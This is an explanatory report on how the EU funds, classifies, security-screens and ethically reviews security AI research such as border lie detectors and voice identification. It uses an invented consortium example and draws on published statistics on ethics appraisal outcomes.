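# Oversight of publicly funded security AI research whose results are kept confidential

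## What is funded, what is withheld and who needs to check it

The European Union funded iBorderCtrl, a border research project in which researchers tested an automated lie detector. The agency that managed the grant withheld the project's ethics reports from the public. Patrick Breyer, a member of the European Parliament, sued for their release in March 2019 (EU Reporter, 2021).

Security AI research develops artificial intelligence for police forces, border guards, intelligence services and people who defend computer networks. The technology includes software that identifies people by face or voice, systems that monitor borders or online posts, and programs that estimate where crimes are likely or who is likely to commit them. It also includes models that search network traffic for signs of intrusion and help stop it.

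The European Commission's *Horizon Europe Work Programme 2026-2027* (2025) gives a fair picture of the security research the EU currently wants to fund. Its civil security topics include advanced border surveillance, tools for detecting and investigating online harms, the reliability of methods for assessing a person's age at the border, and "lawful access to data", meaning ways for police to obtain digital evidence with legal authority. SafeTravellers, a project already running, combines several biometric measurements to identify people at border crossings, according to the European Commission's *Exhibition* page for a security research event. *Horizon Europe 2025*, from Germany's national coordination centre for cybersecurity (NKCS), listed €40 million for generative AI that detects and counters cyberattacks, with grants of €12 million to €14 million each.

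### From call to deliverable

Horizon Europe is the EU's research programme for 2021 to 2027, and its "Civil Security for Society" part pays for most of this work. The Commission first issues a call that lists topics and a budget for each. Applicants respond with a proposal, normally as a consortium of universities, companies and public bodies that divide the work and the grant among them.

In this field, the consortium includes the future users. Horizonte Europa's *Opportunities in the call-2026 of Cluster-3 "Civil Security" Horizon Europe* (2026), written by Spain's advisers to applicants, describes police forces, forensic institutes and border bodies as compulsory partners, on terms that vary by topic. A police force that joins can therefore see results that the public cannot, but it also has an interest in the tool getting built.

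The European Research Executive Agency (REA), which manages most of these grants for the Commission, then organises the evaluation. At least three outside experts score each proposal on excellence, impact and implementation, according to the Israel Innovation Authority's applicant guide, *Cluster 3 Civil Security for Society*. Before anyone signs a contract, an ethics review looks for ethical and rights issues in the plan, and a security scrutiny determines whether the project's information needs protection. For the 2025 call, *Info Days 2025*, by REA coordinators Longo and Brizzolara (2025), schedules both checks for January to March 2026, alongside the last stages of scoring.

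Successful applicants sign a grant agreement, a contract that sets out the work they must do and the deliverables they must hand over, such as reports, datasets and prototypes. Each deliverable has a dissemination level, which determines who may see it. Most of what an outsider would want to know about a system, such as how often it fails and on which people, is in the deliverables.

### How much money, and for how many projects

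Horizon Europe allocates about €1.6 billion of its €95.5 billion budget, or under 2 percent, to civil security research, according to 2022 figures in *EU: Research ethics in Horizon Europe*, from the civil liberties group Statewatch. Single grants usually run from €1 million to €6 million and can cover all of a project's costs, according to Innovate UK Business Connect's *Horizon Europe 2025 work programme Cluster 3*.

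The 2026 call closed on 5 November and drew 667 proposals, as Mugur (2026) reported in *Horizon Europe Cluster 3*. Applicants will hear the outcome in April 2027, according to the European Research Executive Agency's *Better Protect the EU and its Citizens against Crime and Terrorism* page. The latest available success rates are for the 2024 calls and appear in Business Finland's *Call specific success rates* (2026).

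| Area | Eligible proposals, 2024 | Funded, 2024 | Proposals submitted, 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Crime and terrorism | 107 | 10 | 131 |
| Border management | 46 | 7 | 49 |
| Infrastructure | 66 | 3 | 131 |
| Disaster resilience | 113 | 8 | 305 |
| Cross-cutting security research | 27 | 6 | 51 |
| Cybersecurity | 150 | 12 | separate call |

In total, the 2024 calls funded 46 of 509 eligible proposals, or 9 percent. Competition for the police money has grown quickly since 2022, when the crime and terrorism call funded six of 31 eligible proposals. The budget is divided by policy area, so none of these figures isolates AI. A forensics or disaster project may contain a good deal of AI or none at all.

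Military research has its own programme, the European Defence Fund, which has €7.3 billion for 2021 to 2027, more than four times the civil security budget. The Commission chose 57 projects from 410 proposals in the fund's 2025 calls. The Brussels Times' *EU defence fund channels €1 billion into drones, cyber and Eastern Flank* (2026) lists AI and cyber defence among their subjects. One project, STRATUS, will develop an AI-powered cyber-defence system for drone swarms. Spending by national governments and their intelligence services comes on top of both programmes.

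### Two senses of "dual use"

This research is often called "dual use", a term with two meanings. In export law, a dual-use item has both civil and military applications. For example, border guards or an infantry unit can use a camera system that picks out a moving person at night. In the ethics of science, the term means work that someone could use for good or harm, whether or not an army is involved. The same camera system could help a government track down its critics.

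Grinbaum and Adomaitis (2023), in *Dual Use Concerns of Generative AI and Large Language Models*, compare the two meanings and point out that the broader one could cover almost anything, since almost anything can do harm. Kitchen knives, for example, are used in at least half of knife crimes, but nobody would hold their manufacturers responsible. They therefore suggest counting a technology as dual use only when it has a demonstrable potential for large-scale harm through malevolent or negligent use. Biologists and their funders already use a similar threshold for "dual-use research of concern", and Grinbaum and Adomaitis want funders to extend it to generative AI.

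The difference matters because an entirely civil project can still be dangerous in the wrong hands, and screening for military use would miss it. Neither sense accounts well for the harm a technology can do when people use it as intended. For example, a border guard who uses a lie detector correctly may still turn away an honest traveller.

### Safety and rights

Anyone who checks a security AI project therefore has two jobs. One is to check safety, which means finding out whether someone outside the project could misuse or copy the system, whether training data containing real people's faces or case files could leak, and whether the system works. A threat detector that misses threats is a safety failure even if nobody attacks it, because officers will rely on it.

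The other job of oversight is to check how the research affects people's rights. Surveillance tools intrude on privacy by design, so reviewers need to ask how far they intrude and on whose authority. A face recognition system may make more mistakes with some ethnic groups than with others, which is discrimination whatever its average accuracy. At a border, an error can deprive a person of the chance to claim asylum. In a criminal case, a defendant who cannot find out how a program produced the evidence has a poor chance of contesting it, which affects the right to a fair trial.

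The Commission's work programme places fundamental rights "at the heart of security research" and asks for solutions "as minimally intrusive as possible". To establish whether a given project meets that standard, someone has to look at the evidence.

Some facts, such as a system's error rates, matter for both jobs. Suppose 100 out of 100,000 travellers are lying about something important, and a lie detector flags 90 percent of the liars and, by mistake, 10 percent of everyone else. Guards will then stop 90 liars and 9,990 honest people, so more than 99 percent of the people they stop will have told the truth. The detector is 90 percent accurate, but it is close to useless here and puts thousands of honest people under suspicion. To do this calculation for a real system, a checker needs an estimate of how common lying is and the system's two error rates, which come from the project's own tests.

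### Who can see what

Several bodies could check this research. They differ in how much of it they can see and how independent they are of the decision to fund it.

| Checker | What it can see | Position |
|---|---|---|
| Funder (the Commission and REA) | Every deliverable, along with the proposal and the correspondence | Chose the project and wants people to use its results |
| Experts whom the funder appoints | The proposal and whatever files the funder sends them | Outside the consortium, but the funder selects and pays them |
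| Auditors and parliaments | Accounts and files on request; some restricted papers under special rules | Independent of the funder; they look mostly at spending and policy |
| Courts and the ombudsman | The disputed documents, once somebody complains | Independent, and confined largely to the complaint |
| The public, including researchers and journalists | Public deliverables, project summaries and what access requests bring out | Independent, with the least to go on |

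The more independent a body is of a project, the less of the research it can see. The funder can read everything, but it also chose the project over about ten rivals and has reasons to want it to succeed. The Commission is open about this interest. In June 2026 its home affairs department and REA brought together almost 40 new security projects in Brussels, and the European Commission's *Projects to Policy Seminar* (2026) gives as one aim that research results should not "end up sitting on a shelf". Applicants must also present a strategy for getting their results into use.

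The funder may still check projects well. An agency that wants border guards to adopt a tool has good reason to find its faults early, and with ten applicants for every grant, it can insist on changes. But if the agency found that a project should never have started, it would have to admit that it had chosen badly. Statewatch makes roughly this complaint, describing the Commission's ethics screening as detailed and lengthy but observing that an automated lie detector passed through it. One project is weak evidence about a whole system, but outsiders can hardly gather better evidence while the files on other projects stay closed.

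Outsiders also cannot ask for a document they have never heard of. The European Ombudsman, who investigates complaints about EU institutions, once inspected the Commission's files after a dispute over access to a contractor's work. The inspection turned up further documents that contained the contractor's substantive findings and that the Commission should have identified in response to the request. The Commission replied that the complainant had never contested their absence, but only someone with access to the files could have known that anything was missing.

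### Reasons to withhold and reasons to publish

The most familiar argument for confidentiality is that criminals adapt. A smuggler who learns which materials a cargo scanner misses will pack accordingly, and a fraudster who knows the threshold of a face-matching system can test forgeries against it. The EU's border agency, Frontex, cited public security when the rescue organisation Sea-Watch asked for records of an aerial operation in July 2021. It withheld 73 documents and argued that blacking out the sensitive parts would leave too little worth releasing. The EU's General Court largely sided with the agency but annulled part of its decision, according to Agence Europe's *EU General Court partially annuls decision by Frontex refusing request for access*.

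Cyber-defence research is kept confidential for a closely related reason. An attacker can use a report that lists the weak points of a hospital network or a power grid until someone repairs them. The danger is temporary, at least where repair is possible, so a reason for secrecy that was sound in the first year of a project may have lapsed by the third.

Companies want confidentiality because they bring existing technology into a consortium and do not want competitors to read how it works. In the iBorderCtrl dispute, according to EU Reporter, the General Court allowed the agency to withhold assessments of the specific technology to protect commercial interests. Defenders of confidentiality add that firms would stop applying if they had to publish, and the public would then lose the research. The 667 proposals of 2026 do not show whether this is true, since those applicants expected the present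 rules to protect them. However, confidentiality on these grounds protects the firm first and public safety only indirectly.

The simplest argument for disclosure is that the public pays for the research, often in full, and the finished systems are used on the public. Citizens cannot debate whether the police should have a tool if they first hear of it once it is in use. Independent researchers also find errors that a project team misses or does not want to look for, but they need the test results to do so.

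The case for openness is stronger for border technology because many of the people it affects cannot vote in the countries that buy it. The digital rights network EDRi raised this in *European court supports transparency in risky EU border tech experiments*, asking what EU research programmes owe to people who are not EU nationals. In the same piece, Petra Molnar, a lawyer at the Refugee Law Lab, called for stricter governance of such experiments because of the harm they do. Publication may be the only way for anyone to examine the system on behalf of travellers from outside the EU.

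The two sides disagree less than it seems, because they are often talking about different documents. The argument that criminals would adapt is strong for a detection threshold or a list of unpatched flaws, weaker for an overall error rate, and weak for a legal opinion on whether the police may use lie detectors at all. Nearly all the reasons for secrecy are reasons against publishing a document, but some people might still safely read it. A smuggler learns nothing when a cleared reviewer (someone with official permission to read classified material) checks a scanner's test results in a locked room. A company might still object if that reviewer used to work for a competitor.

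## How an EU project's results become restricted

A deliverable in a Horizon Europe project can become restricted because security officials decide that its release would help criminals or damage a member state, or because the consortium wants to protect a commercial interest. In either case it may be labelled sensitive (SEN), so an outsider cannot tell from the label alone why a report is missing.

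The Commission calls the security route the "security appraisal". It begins with a form that applicants fill in, and it can end with a refusal to fund the project.

### The legal basis

Article 20 of *Regulation (EU) 2021/695 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2021), which set up Horizon Europe, requires every project to follow the rules on protecting classified information. It also allows the Commission, or the agency that awards the grant, to scrutinise proposals that raise security issues and to carry out checks later. Projects that break the security rules "may be rejected or terminated at any time". The word "may" lets officials decide whether to act, whereas the same regulation requires them to reject or end a project once they have established that it is ethically unacceptable.

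*Commission Decision (EU, Euratom) 2015/444* defines the levels of EU classified information (EUCI), which is information whose disclosure could harm the EU or its member states. *Commission Decision (EU, Euratom) 2021/259* applies the 2015 rules to grants. It specifies who sets the classification, who needs a security clearance and what the grant agreement must contain.

### From the applicant's form to the national experts

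Under Horizon 2020, the programme before Horizon Europe, the Commission checked only proposals on topics it had flagged as security-sensitive, according to the Israel Innovation Authority's *Security Scrutiny*. Every Horizon Europe applicant now completes a security issues table. *Horizon Europe Security Appraisal Procedure*, a presentation by Chondrogianni (2021) for the Commission's home affairs department (DG HOME), lists the table's three main questions: whether the work involves classified information or materials, whether anyone could misuse the results, and whether national security restrictions or other security issues apply.

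Applicants on a flagged topic must also write a security section naming the deliverables that need protection and the people who will look after them. According to Misiak (2026) in *Security Appraisal*, the Commission flags most civil security topics. Some calls include a warning about restricted results. *Security Scrutiny and Classified Information in Horizon Europe proposals*, by Martínez-Garcia, reproduces a 2021 infrastructure topic with a warning that covered both sensitive and classified results.

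Officials then review only the proposals that score above the threshold and are in line for funding. The stages below follow the European Commission's *HE Programme Guide* (2025).

| Stage | Who does it | What they work from | What they can do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Self-assessment | Applicant | Its own plans | Declare issues and propose labels |
| Pre-screening (unflagged topics) | Staff of the body that awards the grant, such as REA | The proposal and the applicant's answers | Pass the proposal to DG HOME |
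| Screening (unflagged topics) | DG HOME staff | The pre-screening results | Send the proposal to scrutiny, or let it go |
| Scrutiny | National security experts, with the Commission in the chair | The proposal and its security section | Set conditions, restrict deliverables, have the proposal refused |
| Security checks | The Commission or the funding body | The project's work and its handling of information | Demand compliance or end the grant |

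A proposal on an unflagged topic reaches pre-screening only if the applicant answers yes to a question or the agency's staff notice a problem. Horizon Europe also funds AI under its digital and industrial programme, where the Commission flags only some topics. A project on speech recognition for call centres, for example, might produce a method for identifying speakers, which both police and stalkers could use. If the applicant answers no to every question and the staff notice nothing, no security expert will read the proposal.

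The scrutiny group had 58 experts in October 2023, according to *Apectos de Seguridad e información confidencial* (Martínez-Garcia, 2023), a presentation for Spanish applicants. They usually work for a national security authority or a ministry such as home affairs or justice. Under Horizon 2020, experts from the countries taking part in a project read its proposal, according to *Secure Societies SC7 Calls 2019*, a set of slides for applicants. *Measures concerning security sensitive or classified content*, from HaDEA, the EU agency that manages health and digital grants, describes much the same arrangement today. These experts are independent of REA, but an expert may come from the same ministry as a police partner in the project, because home affairs ministries often oversee the police.

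The experts label a project's documents before anyone signs the grant agreement. Nobody has written the documents yet, so the experts rely on each one's title and description in the proposal. They can predict that a report on the weaknesses of a face-matching system will be sensitive, but they can't know what those weaknesses will be.

### What the experts can order

If the experts find no security concern, the grant agreement needs no security section. Otherwise they write a summary report with conditions, which the consortium must normally meet before it gets the grant. They can restrict who sees a deliverable, classify it, or call for a project security officer or an advisory board. According to the European Commission's programme guide, they can also ask the consortium to train its staff, give less detail, use a fake scenario instead of a real one, or change the scope of part of the work.

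They can also find a proposal too sensitive to fund, because of the information involved or because the applicants lack the skills or authorisations to handle it. The Commission then rejects the proposal. It gives the applicants its reasons, unless those are classified, and tells them how to appeal.

Scrutiny can also delay a grant. The funder must normally sign the grant agreement within eight months of the deadline for proposals, but the European Union's regulation allows more time when a proposal goes to scrutiny. For the 2026 civil security call, the eight months end in early July 2027.

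Official accounts differ on who formally makes the decision. HaDEA says the national security authorities decide which parts of a project need protection. Under Decision 2021/259, the body that awards the grant chooses the classification level or, where an agency such as REA manages the grant, the Commission department that delegated the work does. This makes little practical difference to the consortium, because the Commission instructs it to copy the levels set in the scrutiny report into its grant agreement.

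### The labels

The definitions in this table come mainly from Misiak, and the conditions of access to classified material from the European Commission's decision on classified grants.

| Label | What it covers | Who may see it |
|---|---|---|
| Public (PU) | Information that is fully open | Anyone |
| Sensitive (SEN), other than for security | Trade secrets, confidential data, results awaiting intellectual property protection | Those whom the grant agreement allows |
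| Sensitive (SEN), for security reasons | Unclassified information with security implications, such as gaps in existing systems | The consortium, the Commission and approved outsiders who need to know |
| RESTRICTED | Disclosure could be disadvantageous to the EU or a member state | Listed organisations, for staff who need to know; normally no clearance |
| CONFIDENTIAL | Disclosure could harm their essential interests | As above, with a security clearance |
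| SECRET | Disclosure could seriously harm their essential interests | As above, with a security clearance |
| TOP SECRET | Disclosure could cause exceptionally grave harm | Horizon Europe cannot fund such work |

The word "confidential" can be confusing because it has had two meanings in EU projects. In capitals, it is a level of EU classification that involves vetting by national authorities. Horizon 2020 also used it as the ordinary label for unpublished deliverables, which Horizon Europe now marks SEN (sensitive).

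### What goes into the grant agreement

The consortium writes the experts' conditions into a security section of the grant agreement, which makes them contractual duties. The European Commission's template for this section, *Information on Security Issues (Security Section)* (2022), includes a table for security-sensitive deliverables. Each row names the deliverable, the partner in charge of it and the organisations that may have access. In principle, nobody else outside the consortium and the funder may read the deliverable, and the consortium needs the funder's written approval to change the table.

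A project that uses or produces classified information also needs a Security Aspects Letter. This is a standard text in which the consortium fills in only the partners that need clearance and any relevant agreements with non-EU countries. Under the letter, the Commission exercises the rights of the "originator", the body under whose authority the information is created and classified. The researchers who wrote a classified report therefore do not control it, and they need written consent to use it for anything beyond the grant. A researcher who found a serious fault in a classified system would need that consent before showing the evidence to an outside specialist.

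The Security Classification Guide, attached to the letter, lists every classified document the project will use and every classified deliverable it will produce, with the level of each and the role of each organisation. These roles include "reader only", for an organisation that may see a deliverable but doesn't work on it, and "blind contributor", for one that works on a deliverable it may not see. A consortium partner that isn't listed in the guide has no access. The consortium can divide a deliverable into parts with different levels.

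An outside checker could in theory get access under the "reader only" role, since the consortium may list a third party with an established need to know. The template does not specify whether wanting to check the system's effect on rights would count as such a need. The consortium would have to propose the checker, and the funder would have to agree.

### Checks during and after the project

Once work begins, the security advisory board reads the results as they appear. The template requires a board for projects with classified information, and the national experts can recommend one for others. The board has an odd number of members, at least three, who are either representatives of the future users or external reviewers. They look for sensitive information in the deliverables and can propose that the funder classify them, declassify them or take other steps against misuse. The board can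 catch problems that the national experts could not have foreseen. However, the consortium proposes the board's members, and their job is to judge what needs protection, not whether the system works or treats people fairly.

The Commission or the funding body may also carry out security checks "where appropriate", so they decide when to check. According to *Horizon Europe Security Appraisal Procedure* (2025), a presentation for national advisers on EU grants, the Commission's own security service investigates breaches in cooperation with member states. A consortium that fails to follow its Security Aspects Letter can lose the grant.

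Clearance requirements make it harder to bring in independent specialists. A national authority must vet an outside expert before the funder can hire them for a review or audit that involves CONFIDENTIAL or SECRET material. Under Decision 2021/259, the funder must check the expert's clearance, and if necessary start the vetting, at least six months before the contract begins. Few academics who study bias in speech or face recognition are likely to hold a clearance. If a project's last classified test report arrives in its final months, an expert who still needs clearance may start too late to change anything.

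Labels can become more or less restrictive. DG HOME, together with the project's officers and the advisory board, assesses requests to change them, and it can revisit the deliverables of projects that have ended. But for unclassified deliverables that are sensitive for security reasons, the template sets no date for the restriction to expire or be reviewed. A label may therefore remain after the weakness that justified it is gone, unless somebody asks for a change.

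### Secrecy or misuse

Officials have given different accounts of what the scrutiny is for. In November 2025, the *Horizon Europe Security Appraisal Procedure* slides limited its scope to the "protection of EU Classified Information" and explicitly excluded ethics and dual use. About three months later, Misiak said its purpose was to assess and address the potential misuse of results, for example by criminals or terrorists.

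The security appraisal covers more than classified information, so the narrower account cannot be right if taken literally. The November slides themselves list misuse among the appraisal's objectives, and according to the slides, the experts can restrict deliverables without classifying them. SEREN5's *Horizon Europe Security Appraisal Process* (2024), an invitation to a training session for applicants, gives the main objectives as finding security issues in proposals and recommending what to do about them, with classification as one option.

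The programme guide, the Commission's general guidance for applicants, combines the two accounts. According to the guide, the review focuses on protecting sensitive and classified information, while the scrutiny is meant to address misuse that could serve crime or terrorism or damage critical infrastructure. Chondrogianni used almost the same words in 2021, so the November slides probably do not reflect a change of policy. The experts are meant to reduce the danger of misuse, mainly by controlling information.

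On this reading, the exclusion of "dual use" most likely refers to the term's export-law sense. The experts consider the other sense, harmful misuse, only in part. The official examples all concern criminals, terrorists or attacks on infrastructure, and they omit cases such as a police force using a finished tool against journalists or a border guard trusting it too much.

The experts do not test whether the technology works, because scrutiny is not a technical re-evaluation of the proposal, as Chondrogianni points out. Their power extends beyond labels to asking for changes to the research itself, but they use it to keep dangerous knowledge from the wrong people. A separate ethics appraisal covers effects on people's rights.

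### Confidentiality on commercial grounds

A consortium can also mark a deliverable SEN because it contains trade secrets, commercially sensitive details or an invention that a partner wants to patent. The national experts have no say in this. Martínez-Garcia tells applicants that intellectual property and commercial secrets fall outside the scrutiny, and the European Commission tells them in its template to leave such deliverables out of the security table.

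The consortium makes the first decision by proposing a dissemination level for each deliverable in its application. The conditions of the grant agreement then govern access. The funder is a party to that agreement and could object before signing. Misiak (2025), in *Security Appraisal*, told applicants to focus on security when they assess the level, but the label also covers trade secrets.

It is much less clear who reviews the decision. Neither the programme guide's chapter on security nor Misiak's slides mention anyone responsible for checking whether a claimed trade secret is one, or for removing the label when the reason for it has expired. Some reasons do expire, such as the need to protect a result until a company has secured its patent. The Commission also expects grant holders to make their results public as soon as feasible. But the consortium is best placed to know when a commercial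 reason has expired, and its members may prefer not to say so.

Commercial labels can also cover information that has little to do with inventions. A high error rate would put buyers off, so a company could sincerely believe that publishing it would damage the business. A police force or a defendant would have an equally legitimate interest in seeing it. An outsider can contest the label by requesting the document, but the request can fail on grounds of commercial interests, as it partly did in the iBorderCtrl case.

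### An invented example

Suppose a police force, a university and a speech-technology company want to build a tool that identifies people by voice, comparing a recorded threat or an intercepted call with recordings of known suspects. They apply under a flagged topic on organised crime, so their proposal goes straight to the national experts once it scores well enough. They answer yes to all three main questions in the security issues table because the project will use classified documents about the police's interception system, a criminal could use its test results to avoid identification, and national rules limit what the police may reveal about interception.

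The project has six deliverables, which might receive these labels:

| Deliverable | Label | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Study of the law on voice evidence | PU | It discusses published law and would not help a criminal |
| 2. Recordings of 2,000 volunteers | SEN, not for security | The recordings are confidential personal data |
| 3. Voice-matching software | SEN, commercial | It contains the company's existing code and a method that the company hopes to patent |
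| 4. Test report, with error rates by language, accent and recording quality | SEN, for security | It shows which recordings defeat the tool |
| 5. Trial on past police investigations | RESTRICTED | Details of real cases could make police operations less effective |
| 6. Report on connecting the tool to the interception system | CONFIDENTIAL | It describes capabilities whose disclosure could damage intelligence operations |

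Martínez-Garcia gives intelligent surveillance and organised crime as examples of sensitive subjects, and capability and vulnerability assessments as examples of sensitive results. A test report on how well a police AI tool performs fits both descriptions, so the document a checker most needs is also among the most likely to be restricted.

Some details in the report are more dangerous to publish than others. If the report reveals that the tool fails on calls shorter than four seconds, kidnappers will keep their calls short. Criminals would gain much less from learning that the tool wrongly matches speakers with a certain regional accent twice as often as other speakers, because few people can change their accent convincingly. But that figure could be decisive for an innocent person with that accent. The consortium could publish the error rates for each group and put the call lengths in a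 sensitive annex. The experts could encourage this by asking for less detail in the public version, but the template doesn't oblige the consortium to produce a public version.

The experts could suggest using invented cases instead of real ones in the trial on past investigations. The consortium might then be able to publish the report, but the trial would show less about how well the tool works with bad phone lines, background noise and frightened callers. A published test on easy material could even lead readers to overestimate the tool.

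Classification can give some members of a consortium access to a report and deny it to others. For the report on the interception system, the Security Classification Guide might list the police force as main contributor and the university as a blind contributor. The university's engineers would then supply the matching module without being allowed to read how it performs on intercepted calls. If the system compresses the sound in a way that doubles the number of false matches, the engineers may never learn of the fault, even though they are best able to repair it.

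The national experts would have considered the security labels on deliverables 4, 5 and 6, but not the company's claim that its software must stay secret. The public would be able to read the legal study.

### How many deliverables are restricted

The official guidance and presentations on the appraisal don't give the number of sensitive or classified deliverables, or the number of proposals that the Commission refused as too sensitive. According to Martínez-Garcia, EU research projects usually have classified deliverables rather than being classified as a whole. Her presentation also includes material from Spain's national security office, which mentions classification guides with 30 or 40 entries and as many as 832. Those figures are for classified programmes in general, and they count entries in a guide rather than the share of a project's work that the public cannot see.

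A count of SEN deliverables would be of limited use unless it separated those restricted for security reasons from those restricted for commercial ones. If most of the restricted test reports were withheld for commercial reasons, the national experts would have had no part in those decisions.

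## How the funder checks ethics and rights inside a project

The ethics appraisal is separate from the security appraisal. Outside experts read proposals that are in line for funding and can attach conditions to a grant or block it. The same rules apply in every field, from research on mice to border surveillance.

### What applicants declare

Applicants first complete an Ethics Issues Table, a list of yes-or-no questions on subjects ranging from human embryos to AI. If they answer yes to any question, they must write a self-assessment that describes the problem and how they will deal with it. According to the University of Ljubljana's *Guide on Ethics Appraisal Procedure in Horizon Europe* (2026), the form allows 5,000 characters for each of its two parts, although applicants can add an annex.

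The table below summarises the parts of the European Commission's *How to complete your ethics self-assessment* (2021) that matter most for security AI.

| Subject | What the Commission asks about | What applicants must explain |
|---|---|---|
| Human participants | People who take part in the research, or whom researchers observe or track | How they will obtain informed consent, what harm could occur and how likely it is |
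| Personal data | Biometric data, profiling, systematic monitoring, location tracking, data on criminal convictions | Why they need the data, what the risks are and how people will learn that the project is profiling them |
| AI | Discrimination, influence on human decisions, harm to society such as mass surveillance | How they will avoid bias, how humans will keep meaningful control and why the technology is needed |
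| Misuse | Unethical uses of the results, or harm if someone modifies them | The risks and how the project will prevent misuse |

Horizon 2020 had a similar table, which *Ethical funding for trustworthy AI* describes as "essentially a checklist" of actions and documents. This criticism applies less to the AI questions, which the Commission added for Horizon Europe. Applicants must consider "plausible alternative uses" of a system as well as its intended use, and their risk assessment must cover the period after deployment. In serious cases, they also need an assessment of the system's effect on human rights.

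The consortium behind the voice-identification tool imagined earlier would have something to declare on all four subjects. Voice recordings that identify people are biometric data, police files contain data on offences, and the tool might work less well for some accents. The people recorded in past investigations probably never agreed to take part in research, so the consortium would need a legal basis other than consent, such as a national law that allows it to use their voices.

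### How reviewers decide

If an applicant declares no ethics issues, the funder's staff may confirm this and clear the proposal themselves. Otherwise two ethics experts screen it, according to the European Commission's *Ethics in Horizon Europe* (2022), a set of slides for reviewers that Statewatch obtained. The experts read the table, the self-assessment, the list of participants and the full project description.

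The experts can clear the proposal, require monitoring of the project, or send it to a full ethics assessment. If they clear it, they may not add comments or recommendations to their report, with narrow exceptions. An expert with a minor concern, for example that a face-recognition test includes too few older women, must therefore require monitoring or leave the concern out of the report.

The full assessment is for "serious or complex" issues. The Commission's examples include surveillance technology that is not necessary or proportionate in a democratic society, automated psychological profiling, and covert research that follows people making irregular border crossings. Any project that uses human embryos goes to full assessment automatically, but screeners decide case by case whether a surveillance project does.

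According to *Ethics Appraisal Procedure*, a presentation for the Commission (Fernandez-Ranada, 2026), at least four external experts carry out the assessment. They can clear the proposal, ask for more information or set requirements that the consortium must meet. Experts can refuse clearance only after a second assessment. The Commission reserves this for exceptional cases in which the first panel cannot draw up suitable requirements, so a serious objection usually leads to requirements rather than refusal. If the experts refuse clearance, the funder must reject the proposal, give its reasons and tell the applicants how to appeal.

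The funder selects and pays the experts. The programme guide does not specify their fee or how long they have for each proposal. At a 2022 training session, the Commission gave reviewers at most 30 minutes to read a practice case and prepare a report, but that limit applied only to the exercise.

### Requirements and ethics deliverables

The assessment panel might require a consortium to change its methods, supply missing approvals, report regularly to the funder or appoint an ethics adviser. The consortium must meet some of these requirements before it signs the grant agreement. The others become "ethics deliverables", documents it must submit by set dates during the project. For the voice tool, one deliverable might be a plan for testing error rates by accent, due before the police trial begins.

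Under Horizon 2020, experts wrote requirements for most of the ethics issues they found. Under Horizon Europe, they write requirements only when a proposal goes to full assessment, according to the European Commission's *Ethics in Horizon Europe* (2023). The Commission calls the new approach "risk-based and trust-based". It spares applicants much paperwork, but most projects now have no ethics deliverables that reviewers required.

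A cleared project still has ethical obligations. Its self-assessment becomes part of the grant agreement, so a consortium that promised to test for bias is contractually bound to do so. According to the University of Ljubljana, every ethics report also reminds grant holders that they must deal with any new issues and should tell the funder about substantial ones. However, nobody outside the consortium necessarily checks whether it meets these obligations.

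### The project's own adviser

An ethics adviser is an outside specialist who helps the consortium deal with ethical problems and reports on them to the funder. Projects with several serious issues may have a board instead. The consortium can propose an adviser, or the reviewers can require one and specify what the adviser should examine. The consortium chooses the person in either case.

The European Commission tries to protect the adviser's independence by excluding anyone who helped prepare the proposal, would benefit from the project, has authority over a partner or collaborates closely with the research group. Its 2021 guide requires advisers to come from outside the host institution, but its 2023 slides require them only to be outside the project and the department doing the research. Under the slides' rule, a university could appoint one of its own professors from another faculty.

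Advisers cannot stop the work, and the Commission does not hold them responsible for the project's compliance. Their influence comes mainly from their reports, because their warnings can lead the funder to open an ethics check. Reviewers may also suggest an "ethics mentor", usually an experienced colleague, who is not independent and does not have to report to anyone.

There is little evidence on how advisers behave in practice. In *Putting critique to work*, Leese, Lidén and Nikolova (2019) draw on their own ethics work in EU security research. They argue that such work can bring criticism directly to the people who build security technology. But they also describe how pressure from political ambitions, commercial interests and the demands of security professionals can reduce the ethicist's role to rubber-stamping the project. Their account does not show how often this happens, but it suggests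 that an adviser can meet every formal test of independence and still find it hard to change a project.

### Checks once the work has started

Reviewers can recommend a check in advance, and the funder can also start one itself, for example because the consortium has submitted poor documents or begun an unexpected activity. The European Commission distinguishes three procedures in its programme guide:

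- In an **ethics check**, the funder's project officer or ethics officer examines the project, sometimes with outside experts.
- In an **ethics review**, up to five external experts examine it in depth and may visit the site.
- The Commission can order an **ethics audit** if it suspects a substantial breach of ethical principles, research integrity or the law.

Checks and reviews rely on information from the consortium. A visiting expert can ask for test results, but may not know about a trial that the consortium failed to mention. If the funder finds a serious problem, it can amend the agreement, or reduce or end the grant.

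These powers apply to the grant, so they offer little control over a system that a police force adopts after the project ends. The Commission does ask applicants to consider later use, which critics overlook when they say that the scheme looks only at the research. But applicants must predict that use before they have built anything. If a border force later uses a tool on children, or connects it to a much larger database, the ethics appraisal provides no routine way to compare the prediction with what happened.

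### How often reviewers object

The most detailed figures come from two studies of Horizon 2020. *Ethics appraisal procedure in 79,670 Marie Skłodowska-Curie proposals* (De Waele, Wizel and colleagues, 2021) analyses records of fellowships and training projects from 2014 to 2020. *Ethics issues identified by applicants and ethics experts in Horizon 2020* (Buljan, Pina and Marušić, 2021) covers some of the same schemes as well as grants from the European Research Council (ERC), which funds basic research. The Horizon Europe figures come from the European Commission's 2023 slides.

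| Outcome | De Waele and colleagues: 14,724 screened proposals | Buljan and colleagues: 8,482 proposals selected for funding | Horizon Europe: signed projects, October 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cleared, or no issue found | 28% | 42% | 89.71% |
| Cleared with conditions | 56% | 58% | 10.19% |
| Refused | 1 proposal | Not reported | Not applicable |
| Incomplete or unlabelled | 16% | Not reported | 0.09% |

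The last column could not include refusals, because a project without clearance never signs a grant agreement. The Commission's slides show that 57 percent of eligible Horizon Europe proposals raised at least one ethics issue, so many projects with a recognised issue must have received clearance without conditions. The change in procedure probably explains much of the fall in conditions since Horizon 2020, although the columns also cover different kinds of research.

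None of these figures is specific to security projects. The training networks may be the closest comparison, since they involve several institutions. According to Buljan and colleagues, 14 percent of them received no conditions, compared with 43 percent of individual fellowships. A police technology consortium might well raise more issues than either.

Reviewers can attach conditions that fix a project's problems instead of rejecting it, which can explain why only one of 14,724 proposals was refused. De Waele and colleagues similarly suggest that early review explains why reviewers recommended later checks for only 458 proposals, or 3.1 percent. They could not test this, because they had only summary data and did not know how many of the checks took place or what the results were. Their lead author and one of Buljan's co-authors worked for REA, which ran the scheme.

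The refusal count may also be too low. Neither study could follow the fellowship and network proposals that went to full assessment, which the Commission's research department handled separately. Refusals would be most likely among those proposals.

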